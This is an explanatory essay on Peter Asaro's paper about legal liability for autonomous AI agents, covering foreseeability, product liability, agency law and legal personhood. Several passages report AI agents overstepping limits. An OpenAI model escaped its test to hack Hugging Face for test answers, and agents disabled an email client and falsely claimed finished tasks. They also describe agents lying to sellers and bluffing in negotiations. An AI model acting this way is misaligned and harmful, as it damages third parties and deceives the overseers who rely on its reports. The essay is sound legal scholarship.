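# Peter Asaro's "The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents"

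## The paper, its question and the law it assumes

*The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016) is a five-page paper by Peter Asaro, a philosopher who teaches media studies at The New School. It concerns liability, meaning a legal duty to pay for a harm or be punished for it, when software or a robot does the harm without a human directing each step. Asaro calls such machines autonomous artificial agents. His examples are mostly modest, such as personal shopping assistants, self-driving cars, and a shopping bot that bought illegal goods on the dark web as part of an art project, though he also mentions autonomous weapons. He reasons that if society wants the benefits of machines that operate unsupervised on the internet and in the streets, it needs a way to manage liability for the damage they do.

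Asaro presented the paper at Stanford in March 2016, at a spring symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It is on pages 190 to 194 of the proceedings. AAAI's *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents* (2016) lists fourteen symposium papers, several of them about building morality into machines: decision trees for simple moral machines, a minimal model of an artificial moral agent, and guilt for non-humans. Asaro assumes that machines will not be proper legal or moral agents for some time, and asks what this means for the people who make and use them.

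The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported the research with a grant. The grant page, *Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents*, lists a recommended amount of $116,974, and the abstract there describes a planned book with theoretical results and policy recommendations. There seems to be no record of that book.

### The law in outline

Criminal law lets the state punish people, usually for harm they intended or recklessly risked, while civil law lets the victim claim compensation. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may go to prison under criminal law and owe the cyclist's hospital bills under civil law. Most civil claims over accidents fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

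The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual damage. Suppose a shopkeeper mops the floor without putting out a sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. The shopkeeper owed customers reasonable care and failed to take it, and that failure caused the damage, a broken wrist. These elements depend on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the shopkeeper's place would have anticipated the harm. A fall on a wet floor is foreseeable. If a light fitting had fallen because of a flaw that no inspection could reveal, the shopkeeper would probably not be liable for negligence.

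Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective goods. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A kettle has a manufacturing defect if it leaves the factory with a cracked handle that others of its model don't have. It has a design defect if every kettle of its model tips over when full and a wider base would have prevented this. It has a warning defect if it vents steam where people naturally put their hands and the leaflet doesn't mention it. The manufacturer is liable for harm from the cracked handle however careful the factory was, whereas claims about design and warnings depend largely on risks the manufacturer could have foreseen. Asaro's summary of product liability focuses on foreseeable risks. On his account, courts ask whether the manufacturer knew of the problem, whether a reasonable person should have foreseen it, or whether standard industry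 practice would have revealed it.

Product law also recognizes that other people can be at fault. In Asaro's examples, a person who uses a hammer as a weapon is liable, a car's owner must have worn brake pads changed, and the mechanic must change them properly. Asaro assumes that product law covers software. Geistfeld (2025) points out in *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* that American courts are only starting to settle whether it does.

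Two other doctrines matter for the argument. Strict liability does not depend on proof of fault. The keeper of an escaped tiger pays for whatever it does, however strong the cage was. Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong. An employer pays if a delivery driver hits a parked car on the usual round, but if the driver has taken the truck to visit a friend (lawyers call this a frolic), only the driver pays.

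### Liability, responsibility and three kinds of agency

Asaro separates two problems that are easy to confuse. The liability problem is how to keep people legally liable for what increasingly autonomous machines do. The responsibility problem is how to ensure that people take moral responsibility for the machines they make and use. Someone can be legally liable for a harm without feeling responsible for it, or feel responsible without being liable.

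Asaro's remarks on war show the difference between the responsibility problem and the liability problem better than the paper does. In the interview-based profile *AI Researcher Peter Asaro*, Kumar (2016) quotes him describing the responsibility problem: commanders feel less responsible for weapons as those weapons grow less predictable. He also says that a person wrongly targeted by such a weapon has "no real legal recourse", which is close to a pure case of the liability problem. Asaro regards cars as an easier case, partly because their makers are trying to save lives, and the profile mentions that Volvo is prepared to accept full responsibility for accidental harm.

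The paper also distinguishes causal, legal and moral agency, without formally defining any of them. Causal agency is the capacity to cause effects through one's own actions. Asaro uses "legal agent" for a being that the law can hold answerable for its acts. Moral agents are beings whom it makes sense to praise or blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), blame on most accounts requires a causal link to the outcome, an ability to consider the consequences, and freedom to act otherwise.

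A competent adult has all three kinds of agency. A toddler who pushes a vase off a table has causal agency and little else. Asaro notes that parents may be liable for what small children do but usually not for what their grown children do, because by then the children "have learned enough about the world to become their own legal agents". The machines that worry him act as independently as a grown child but have a legal standing like a toddler's. In his 2017 lecture slides, *Regulation and the Liability Problem for Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Asaro puts the "separation of" these kinds of agency at the centre of the liability problem.

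Asaro argues that this separation is new because older dangerous technologies, such as guns, cars, aeroplanes and steam engines, had limited immediate effects, and some person or institution was close enough to answer for them. He allows exceptions, among them nuclear and biological weapons. Human control worked as a "kill switch", because the operator of a crane that swings the wrong way can stop it. It also worked as a "policy lever". Laws act on humans and institutions, as Asaro says in his slides, so a legislature can slow cars by fining drivers.

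Autonomy weakens both functions. There may be nobody watching when someone ought to intervene, and no driver whose conduct a fine would change. Fining a manufacturer also affects how cars behave, but its effect on any particular act is less direct. Besides compensating victims, liability is one of the main ways governments steer technology, which is why Asaro treats a question about damages as central to the control of AI.

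### The argument

In numbered form, the argument runs like this:

1. Autonomous artificial agents, above all those that keep learning after release, do things that the people who build and deploy them cannot foresee, while liability law leans heavily on what people intended or should have foreseen.
2. These agents act in the world independently of their designers and operators, yet they lack legal agency. A court cannot hold the machine liable, and it may find no user whose own act explains the harm.
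3. The law can cope with either condition alone. It copes with unpredictable actors when a legal agent is there to answer, and with things that lack legal agency when they behave predictably.

Conclusion: where both conditions hold, traditional approaches to liability are inadequate, and some harms may leave no one whom the law can hold liable.

Premise 3 matters most for reading Asaro correctly, and he states only half of it outright. He writes that unpredictability "is not an insurmountable problem for liability", because the law could hold liable whoever introduced it, or society could manage the risk in other ways. The other half, that a lack of legal agency is not a serious problem by itself either, is implicit in what he says about ordinary products. A toaster has no legal agency, but it does much the same thing every time, so the manufacturer can anticipate how it will fail. Employees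 are far less predictable, but an employee acting outside the scope of the job is a legal agent and can pay for the damage. A robot that has taught itself something dangerous since it left the factory is as unpredictable as an employee but has no legal agency.

An obvious objection is that the company that released a learning robot introduced the unpredictability. Asaro replies that a learning system's unpredictability comes from the data it learns from, and that data are not a legally responsible agent, unless someone has deliberately tampered with them. His argument depends heavily on this reply, but a court might well say that releasing a machine that learns from whatever it encounters was itself careless.

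In 2016, Asaro says, engineers could still analyse and test what a machine-learning system had learned, much as they test other products. The problem becomes serious when systems keep changing themselves after deployment, and a program capable of open-ended learning might learn things that its manufacturer could not foresee even in principle. The same difficulty arises in criminal law. Prosecutors can charge the people who operate a machine if they can show intent, or a foreseeable risk serious enough for criminal negligence, but the builders of a complex learning system may have had neither intent nor foresight. Ryan Calo, a scholar of robotics law, wrote in a question-and-answer piece for the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School that if a robot does something no one intended or foresaw, "we might have a victim with no perpetrator".

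Asaro's "hard liability problem" is to devise a system that encourages useful innovation and still gives injured people just and adequate compensation. He says that under a good solution, those who carry the liability should be able to understand the risk and have some control over it, and there must be enough money, from large companies or from insurance, to pay the injured. He reviews the remedies already in use, finds each inadequate, and proposes rethinking agency, causality and liability for the new machines. He admits that it is "not yet clear how this might work" and describes a clear framing of the problem as the first step.

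### Matthias's gap and Nissenbaum's many hands

Asaro's reference list omits Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*, which makes a closely related argument. Matthias argued that the manufacturer or operator of a learning machine cannot in principle predict its behaviour and so cannot justly be held responsible for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional concepts cannot bridge. One of his cases is a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer can say that the lift had altered its own parameters since installation. Matthias does not regard such errors as mere product flaws, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

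Matthias reaches his conclusion from the loss of prediction and control alone, while Asaro also relies on the lack of a legal agent. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, except where he sees a need to separate them, and his main concern is the injustice of blaming people for what they could not control. That concern applies less strongly to compensation than to blame, since the law already makes blameless people pay, as it does with the tiger's keeper. Matthias partly concedes this in his notes, where he says that the lift case depends on each country's product liability law and that the manufacturer might still be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers. Asaro's version is more cautious and better suited to a question about courts.

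The separate problem of "many hands", which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996, is that there are too many candidates for blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) lists the levels at which she saw it operate: companies in which nobody makes all the decisions, separate teams writing separate modules, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may be at fault instead of the code. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Any of several people could have prevented the deaths, and it is hard to blame any one of them.

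Asaro mentions many hands only in a footnote, as an exception to his claim that someone could be held responsible for harm from older technologies, and his example is environmental damage. The two problems need different remedies, because a rule that lets the victim recover everything from any one of several liable parties helps greatly with many hands but does not help a victim who cannot show that anyone was liable. An accident may involve both problems. Cooper and colleagues point out that machine-learning systems often include pre-trained models that are themselves the work of many hands, although they think people can meet the technical challenge of tracing such harms.

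### How Asaro's views developed

By 2016, Asaro had been writing about robots and the law for about a decade. In an early paper on robot ethics, he placed robots on a continuum between amoral things and full moral agents, warned against treating them as moral agents too soon, and suggested looking to legal theory for ways to distribute responsibility. He pursued that suggestion in a 2007 workshop paper, "Robots and Responsibility from a Legal Perspective", and in a 2011 book chapter, "A Body to Kick, But Still No Soul to Damn". The chapter's title adapts an old complaint that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick. The 2016 paper relies on the chapter to argue that treating a robot as a fictitious person, like a corporation, does not really solve the problem, partly because nobody knows how to punish a robot.

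In about 2013 Asaro sounded less worried about existing law. He told a reporter for *Legal Issues with Robots*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that product liability has a settled structure and that "for the most part, it applies to these systems as it always has." He expected some difficult cases and new precedents, and thought courts would work out questions such as who is at fault when a driver overrides a self-driving car. Three years later he called traditional approaches inadequate. The two positions are compatible if the earlier remark concerns the robots then on sale and the paper concerns machines that keep learning after sale, and his concession about testing suggests that he saw it this way. If so, his claim that traditional approaches are inadequate covers a narrower class of machines than the paper's title implies.

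The kill switch, the policy lever and the separation of kinds of agency are still in the 2017 slides. Under future work, Asaro lists law, ethics boards, the training of engineers, ethics in the design process, and safety mechanisms inside the machines. These are mostly ways of preventing harm, and the list does not include the new theory of liability he called for in the paper.

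## Unpredictable behaviour and the test of foreseeability

Asaro's first premise is that some artificial agents may be "unpredictable in principle" and many will be "unpredictable in practice", while legal liability depends on prediction. If both claims are right, a company can defeat a victim's case by showing that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Asaro does not define the difference between behaviour that is unpredictable in practice and behaviour that is unpredictable in principle. On a natural reading, behaviour is unpredictable in practice when everything that determines it exists at release but nobody can work through it all. A chess program's code determines every move, yet its author often can't say what it will play next without running it. Behaviour is unpredictable in principle when it depends on data that do not exist yet. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an example. Rachum-Twaig's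 *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* recounts how Microsoft built Tay to learn conversation from Twitter users and shut it down after it posted racist and misogynist tweets. Inspecting Tay at release could not have revealed what it would learn from tweets that nobody had written yet, though people familiar with Twitter might have guessed the general result.

If a system is unpredictable only in practice, the victim can argue in court that the company should have tested it more. If it is unpredictable in principle, more testing would not have helped, so the victim has to argue that the company should not have released it or should have watched it more closely. Asaro links this difference to whether a system stops learning before release.

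Asaro gives a victim three ways to show that a harm was foreseeable, and any one of them is enough. Complaints or engineers' emails could show that the manufacturer knew of the problem, and a test that competitors run routinely could show that industry practice would have revealed it. Without either kind of evidence, the victim can still argue that a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. A harm is unforeseeable in Asaro's sense only if all three arguments fail, which is a demanding condition.

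### Fixed models that surprise their makers

Asaro's concession that engineers could test what a system had learned was fair for a spam filter in 2016. It does not hold for large language models, even though their weights (the numbers set during training) normally stay fixed after release. A language model accepts any text as input, and when it works as an agent, each action changes what it has to respond to next, so tests can cover only a sample of the situations it could face.

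In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on two ready-made models their own email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to break them, and the paper describes eleven failures. One agent had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its email client. Others obeyed people who were not their owners or reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

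The agents could also edit their own memory and operating instructions, so they kept changing even though their models' weights were fixed. This makes Asaro's distinction hard to apply, because whether such a product "keeps learning after release" depends on whether one means the model or the agent.

The study was small, its participants were trying to make the agents fail, and the agents resisted some of the attacks. Its results help both sides of the liability argument. The failures suggest that far more systems are unpredictable in practice than Asaro allowed for in 2016. But twenty people found these failures in two weeks, and a court could well expect a careful company to run a test of that size.

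### The kind of harm and the way it comes about

The main objection to the premise is that courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. If a self-driving car runs a red light for reasons no engineer can explain and hits a pedestrian, the injury is still foreseeable. Rachum-Twaig concedes this, despite arguing that AI is unforeseeable by design.

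Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, cites Asaro for the premise and uses two British cases to show how strong the objection is. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole open and unattended with warning lamps beside it. Children came to play, a lamp fell in, and an explosion burned them. Nobody could have foreseen an explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords allowed the claim. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid, which exploded and burned an employee. On Huberman's reading, the employer should have guarded against a splash. But the employee lost because the Court of Appeal described the risk as burning by splashing, which did not include burning by explosion.

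In both cases a foreseeable hazard led to burns through an unforeseeable explosion. The judges described the risk broadly in *Hughes* and narrowly in *Doughty*. Huberman thinks both approaches may be plausible, which leaves the law indeterminate on a question AI cases will need answered. Must a developer be able to foresee the particular thing a system learned, or is it enough that releasing a system with emergent abilities was risky?

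A defender of Asaro can reply that describing the harm broadly does not help the victim unless somebody was careless. The workers in *Hughes* had left a manhole unattended. Huberman adds a Canadian case from 1971 in which a father improvised a dangerous way of starting a motor toboggan. It ran out of his son's control and broke a gas pipe at a school, causing an explosion. The court described the harm broadly, as physical damage, but it could also point to something foolish the father had done. A company that tested its agent sensibly before releasing it has done nothing comparable, unless releasing it was itself careless.

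Even if the company was careless, the victim has to show that its carelessness caused the harm, and the company can answer that the cause was something the machine encountered later. Huberman doubts that the older English rule in *Re Polemis* (1921) would help. That rule made a careless defendant liable for all the direct consequences, foreseeable or not, but it required a careless act and did not extend to harm from independent causes.

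Judges could avoid these difficulties by always describing the risk very broadly, but they would then be applying strict liability under another name. In Huberman's account, negligence and strict liability differ in how broadly the risk is described. Once the risk is simply that the machine may do something harmful, running the machine at all becomes the wrong. Rachum-Twaig similarly worries that, because a learning machine might cause almost any type of harm, a broad enough test would make everything foreseeable. Rachum-Twaig also predicts that advanced AI will cause types of harm that nobody could foresee. The article's own examples are weak support for this prediction, because Rachum-Twaig was able to foresee them in 2020. They include a home-security robot that mistakes a family member for a burglar and locks them in, and an assistant that passes on its user's medical details.

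The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has since given a fairly confident answer. It finalised its non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the panel expects contracts to settle most disputes within a supply chain, and negligence to govern many of the rest. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the panel's view that developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The panel wrote "acts", though one would expect "harm" after *Hughes*. Foreseeing the kind of act is harder than foreseeing the kind of harm, but much easier than foreseeing the exact sequence of events.

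In its earlier draft, the panel considered the argument that the machine's later learning breaks the link to the developer. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports that the panel thought this possible but expected courts to be slow to accept it, since policy favours finding someone liable. The panel also conceded that AI can reach a goal in unexpected ways that a reasonable programmer might have struggled to predict. APIL, a British association of injury lawyers, asked the panel for more on "unpredictable decision pathways" that cause harm without obvious human fault, which are much the same cases that worried Asaro.

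### A booking agent that lies

Suppose a company sells an agent that it has trained to book hotel rooms at the lowest price. One hotel gives discounts only to relatives of patients at a nearby hospital. The agent falsely tells the hotel that its customer's mother is in intensive care and gets $80 off. Nobody at the company has seen it do this before. The hotel finds out and sues the company for negligence.

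The hotel's lawyer will describe the risk broadly, as the risk that an agent trained to get low prices may mislead sellers. A competent developer should foresee that, and the description suggests precautions. The company could have tested how the agent bargains when no honest discount is available, forbidden it to invent facts, or made customers approve any claim about themselves. If the company did none of this, it looks careless.

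The company's lawyer will describe the risk narrowly, as the risk that the agent will invent a parent in hospital to claim a compassionate rate. Nobody foresaw that, and on the approach in *Doughty* the hotel would probably lose. The hotel could also describe the risk even more broadly, as the risk that the agent will cost somebody money. That is always foreseeable, but the only precaution it suggests is not selling agents.

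The hotel's first description seems the best of the three, because it is about as broad as it can be while still being specific enough for the developer to know what to do differently. It also fits the principle in Huberman that the harm must be of the kind that made the defendant's act careless. But the hotel's claim still fails if the company took all those precautions and the agent lied anyway, because then the company was not careless.

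Apart from the problem of prediction, the hotel has lost money without any injury or damage to property, and Rachum-Twaig notes that tort law is generally reluctant to compensate such losses. In England, according to HSF Kramer, the hotel would need a special relationship in which the developer had assumed responsibility towards it. The hotel has never dealt with the developer, so it probably has no such relationship. A claim against the customer may be more promising, but that depends on who is legally responsible for an agent's acts.

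### Defects, and whether software is a product

A second objection to Asaro is that product liability does not always require foreseeability, as in the case of the kettle with the cracked handle. A victim who could show that an AI system had a manufacturing defect would not need to prove that anyone foresaw the harm.

This helps less than it seems to, because a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, and copies of a fixed model are identical. If one copy lies to hotels, the others probably will too in the same circumstances. That looks like a design defect. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a summary of the law that many courts follow, liability for a design defect depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks, so foreseeability matters again. Some states, including California, also let victims show that a product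 was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which shifts attention from the maker's foresight to the product's performance.

An agent that has rewritten its own instructions is a better candidate for a manufacturing defect, since it no longer matches the others of its model. But it did match them when it was sold, and American law generally looks for the defect at that point. (The European Union's new Product Liability Directive has a separate rule for products that learn.)

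All of this assumes that software is a product. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, quote the Restatement's definition, which begins with "tangible personal property". The Restatement also allows for other things that people distribute and use in a similar way, such as electricity, so there is room to argue. American courts have gone both ways:

- In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for scoring defendants' risk before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.
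- In the litigation over social media and teenagers, a federal judge in California refused in 2023 to give one answer for whole platforms and went through their features one by one.
- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a teenager's suicide go ahead against the maker of a chatbot app. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, and not the ideas or expression in it.

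None of these cases settles the matter, because *Rodgers* is non-precedential and the other two are early rulings by trial judges. Still, the approach in the two later cases would suit a claim about an agent's conduct quite well, since such a claim is about how the agent works and only incidentally about what it says.

In England, according to HSF Kramer's report of the draft statement, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI built into a physical product but probably not AI on its own. The Act covers only death, injury and damage to property. It could apply to a robot vacuum cleaner that burns down a house. The booking agent is not built into a physical product, and the harm it causes is not of a kind the Act covers. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, planned to consult on changes in the second half of 2026.

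### The 2026 test incidents

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent of unknown origin had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own. According to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its guardrails off when the model got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and that by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

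OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's later assessment added a fourth incident, from January.

Whether the incident was foreseeable before July 21 depends on how broadly we describe it. Few details would have suggested that a model would attack another company to steal the answers to a test, and that was a surprise. The broader risk that a model with hacking skills would attack a computer outside the test was foreseeable. The sealed test environment is good evidence of this, since developers seal off a hacking test because they can imagine the hacking getting out. A reasonable person in OpenAI's position would have foreseen the kind of harm, and probably the kind of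 act as well.

There is also evidence that OpenAI had actual knowledge of the risk. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that in the weeks before the breach the company missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Such evidence can decide a case. Huberman describes the 2018 Canadian decision *Rankin's Garage v JJ*, in which two teenagers stole an unlocked car from a garage and crashed it. The injured teenager lost because there was too little evidence that theft by minors was a particular risk at that garage. Hugging Face would have more evidence that the harm it suffered was foreseeable.

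Anthropic, by contrast, found the January incident only in August, because its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed some of the tests with internet access. It is hard to say that a company knew what was in records nobody had read, although a court might ask why nobody had read them. Industry practice would not have helped a victim much either, since Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews, which suggests that such reviews were not yet standard.

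The developers' best defence might come from *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which young offenders escaped through their guards' carelessness and damaged a yacht. Lord Reid said that when a human act comes between the carelessness and the damage, that act must have been very likely, and a mere "foreseeable possibility" is not enough. Huberman asks whether this stricter standard should also apply to autonomous machines. If it does, a developer could argue that before July an escape was possible but unlikely, though OpenAI would struggle to argue this given its earlier warnings.

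This defence is much weaker after July 21, because any developer running such tests then had notice, even if its own models had never escaped. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model in this test was deliberately given internet access and ran without its cyber safeguards, so nobody was relying on a sealed environment. Each public incident makes the next one of its kind foreseeable. Unforeseeable harms are therefore mostly the first of their kind, and Asaro's first premise helps a defendant most in those cases.

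A victim would still have to prove carelessness. This looks possible in Anthropic's July cases, since Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the environment connected to the internet. That is an ordinary human mistake, like leaving a manhole open, and a court could find negligence without asking how the model came to act as it did.

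The harder cases will come once developers have corrected such mistakes. Porcaro argues that advanced AI poses a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger from AI agents. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to the law. This difficulty differs somewhat from the one Asaro described, because a developer could foresee the harm, take every reasonable precaution, and still owe the victim nothing in negligence.

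## Machines that act but cannot themselves be held liable

Asaro's second premise is that if the developer was not careless, the victim may have no one else to sue, because no human directed the particular act and the machine is not a legal person. A legal person is a human being, company or other body that can owe duties and be sued.

Ordinary products seldom leave a victim in this position. Asaro argues that much of the unpredictability of a hammer or a car comes from the people who use and maintain it, and that a court can hold those people liable.

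Asaro says that with an autonomous agent it is "difficult to identify the user or operator, who would normally be liable". This could mean that nobody knows who was running the machine. Hugging Face was in that position for several days in July 2026, and better records would help. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, discusses identifiers that would show when an AI agent is involved, and logs of what it does. It could also mean that the person running the machine is known but did nothing wrong. Asaro's argument depends on the second meaning, since logs cannot establish that a customer was careless if they were not.

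### Children, employees and frolics

In Asaro's analogies with parents and employers, liability passes to another person, either the grown child or the driver who leaves the employer's business for a frolic of their own. A machine might become independent enough that the people behind it are no longer liable, but it cannot become liable in their place.

The analogy with parents is weaker than it looks. In common-law countries, parents are not generally liable for a small child's damage just because they are the parents. The victim usually has to show that the parents supervised the child carelessly, although many American states make parents pay limited sums for deliberate damage. If a well-supervised four-year-old scratches a neighbour's car, the neighbour may recover nothing. French law makes parents liable without proof of fault, so legal systems choose whether to leave such harm uncompensated,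 and some did so before learning machines existed.

The analogy with employees is closer, because a company puts an agent to work much as it puts a driver to work. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, quotes the test for a frolic from the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, under which an act falls outside the job if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The driver visiting a friend has a purpose of his own. The booking agent that invented a mother in intensive care was trying to get its customer a cheaper room, which was its job. If a human travel agent told the same lie, the travel agency would probably have to pay the hotel. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test that OpenAI had set it, so the break-in does not seem to be a frolic either.

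There is a little experimental evidence on the frolic analogy. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, tested whether an AI agent would abandon its task when its tools kept failing. In fifty trials it often changed its methods, sometimes switching programming languages, but it never substituted a different goal, even when it gave up. This was a controlled test of one kind of work, and Asaro also has in mind future systems that generate their own goals. The frolic analogy would fit those systems much better than current agents.

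### The Random Darknet Shopper

Asaro gives one real example of a machine breaking the law, an art project's bot that shopped on the dark web, and he covers it in a single sentence. The Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik built the bot and called it the Random Darknet Shopper. According to Sophos (2015), the bot had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week for three months and chose its purchases at random. They included ten ecstasy tablets and a scan of a fake Hungarian passport. The artists exhibited the purchases in Switzerland.

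On January 12, 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor's office in St. Gallen seized the work. The office said it wanted to destroy the drugs so that they could not endanger anyone. Dazed reports that three months later the office returned the bot and everything it had bought except the ecstasy, which had tested positive for MDMA. The artists had expected, according to Vice, to be charged with drug possession, but they were not. By their account, the prosecutor accepted that possessing the ecstasy was a reasonable way to start a public debate, and that the questions the work raised were interesting enough to justify exhibiting the drugs.

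A responsible human was easy to find here. The artists built the bot, gave it money and sent it to a market well known for drugs. They did not choose ecstasy, but under Swiss criminal law people act intentionally if they think a result possible and accept it. Once the tablets arrived, the artists could see what they were and displayed them anyway, so the possession was their own act. The reasons they quoted from the prosecutor concern whether that act was justified, a question that would make little sense if nobody had acted.

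A less theatrical case would be harder, and much closer to what worries Asaro. Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent for something to help her sleep, and it orders a prescription sedative from an illegal seller. She hasn't seen the order and had no reason to expect it, so she probably lacks the intent required for a drug offence. The agent's developer may lack it too.

### The reply from agency law

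The law can already hold one person responsible for what another does. Under agency law, a contract that an agent makes with authority binds the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. If courts extended this rule and vicarious liability to machines, it would matter much less that a machine cannot be a defendant.

Chopra and White (2011), in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, make an early book-length case for applying agency doctrine to the contracts that artificial agents make and to what such agents know. They also argue that an artificial agent could be a legal person. Asaro cites the book as an example of a "permissive approach", in which society allows autonomous machines and accepts the negative consequences. That seems a little unfair, since the book has a chapter on tort liability.

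Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, do not rely on legal personhood for AI. They regard the people and companies that use AI as the real parties to any dispute. Where a legal rule would normally depend on someone's intent, they would apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care. They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

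Gervais and Nay call an AI system a phantom agent because it affects people's legal rights but cannot bear responsibility. They separate whether a machine is a legal person from whether the law can attribute its conduct to someone who is. A firm that tells an agent to negotiate the best available terms has given it discretion, and they think the firm should bear the risk of how the agent uses it. On this view, a principal is responsible for more when its agent is more autonomous, whereas the frolic analogy suggests it is responsible for less.

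The scholars agree that a human or a company should be liable, but they leave some doubt about whose conduct the court should judge. The court could ask whether the machine's act would have been wrongful for a human employee, in which case the booking agent's lie makes the principal liable, however careful the principal was. Or it could ask whether the people behind the machine took reasonable care, and then a careful principal owes nothing and the hotel goes uncompensated. Ayres and Balkin's comparison with a human agent suggests the first test, but they explain objective standards for machines as standards of reasonable care for the people who implement them, which is the second.

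Gervais and Nay come closer to judging the machine's act. In another experiment, they had pairs of AI agents negotiate a software licence a hundred times. The agents bluffed about budget limits and cost constraints nobody had given them. Gervais and Nay note that principals are generally responsible for misrepresentations an agent makes within its authority. That rule is probably the hotel's best argument, though the principal may be the customer who sent the agent. It seems fair for her to repay an $80 discount she received, but it would seem harsh to make her repay $80,000 if the lie had cost the hotel that much. Kolt would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it, which points to the company that built the agent.

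The Restatement also presents a formal obstacle, because it defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else, and an official comment describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts would have to extend the doctrine or borrow its reasoning. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* proposes an extension that would make deployers vicariously liable and treat machines as legal agents but not legal persons.

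Applying agency law too literally could let principals escape liability. Vladeck discusses HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If an employee on a frolic is no longer an agent, then HAL was nobody's agent by the time it defied its instructions and killed the crew. Vladeck raises this as an argument worth exploring, but when nobody can explain a driverless car's accident, he thinks courts should infer a defect from the accident itself. Kolt quotes a similar worry from the philosopher Matthew Oliver. Because a principal's liability depends on control, operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs, so principals would avoid liability just when their machines were most autonomous.

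Gervais and Nay say that autonomy adds to the principal's liability, while Oliver says that it reduces it, and both are describing real rules. Wide discretion increases the range of acts that count as part of an employee's job. But a firm that gives up control over how the work is done may be dealing with an independent contractor, such as a roofer, and firms are not normally liable for a contractor's wrongs. One reason is that the roofer runs a separate business, can buy insurance and can be sued. None of this is true of a software booking agent, so a court has little reason to treat it like a roofer. Under American law, the firm's right to control the work also matters, so a firm could not avoid liability just by choosing not to use that right. The frolic rule has much the same weakness when applied to machines. When the rule protects a driver's employer, the victim can still sue the driver,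 but a victim could not sue a machine.

### Making the machine a legal person

Another way to create a defendant is to make the machine a legal person, as the law does with companies. Asaro objects, among other things, that it is unclear where such a person would begin and end. Thousands of copies of the booking agent may be running at once. If each copy is a person, the one that lied to the hotel may have existed for only ten minutes. If all the copies are one person, as he says copyright law might suggest, a penalty for one copy's lie also falls on thousands of copies that didn't lie.

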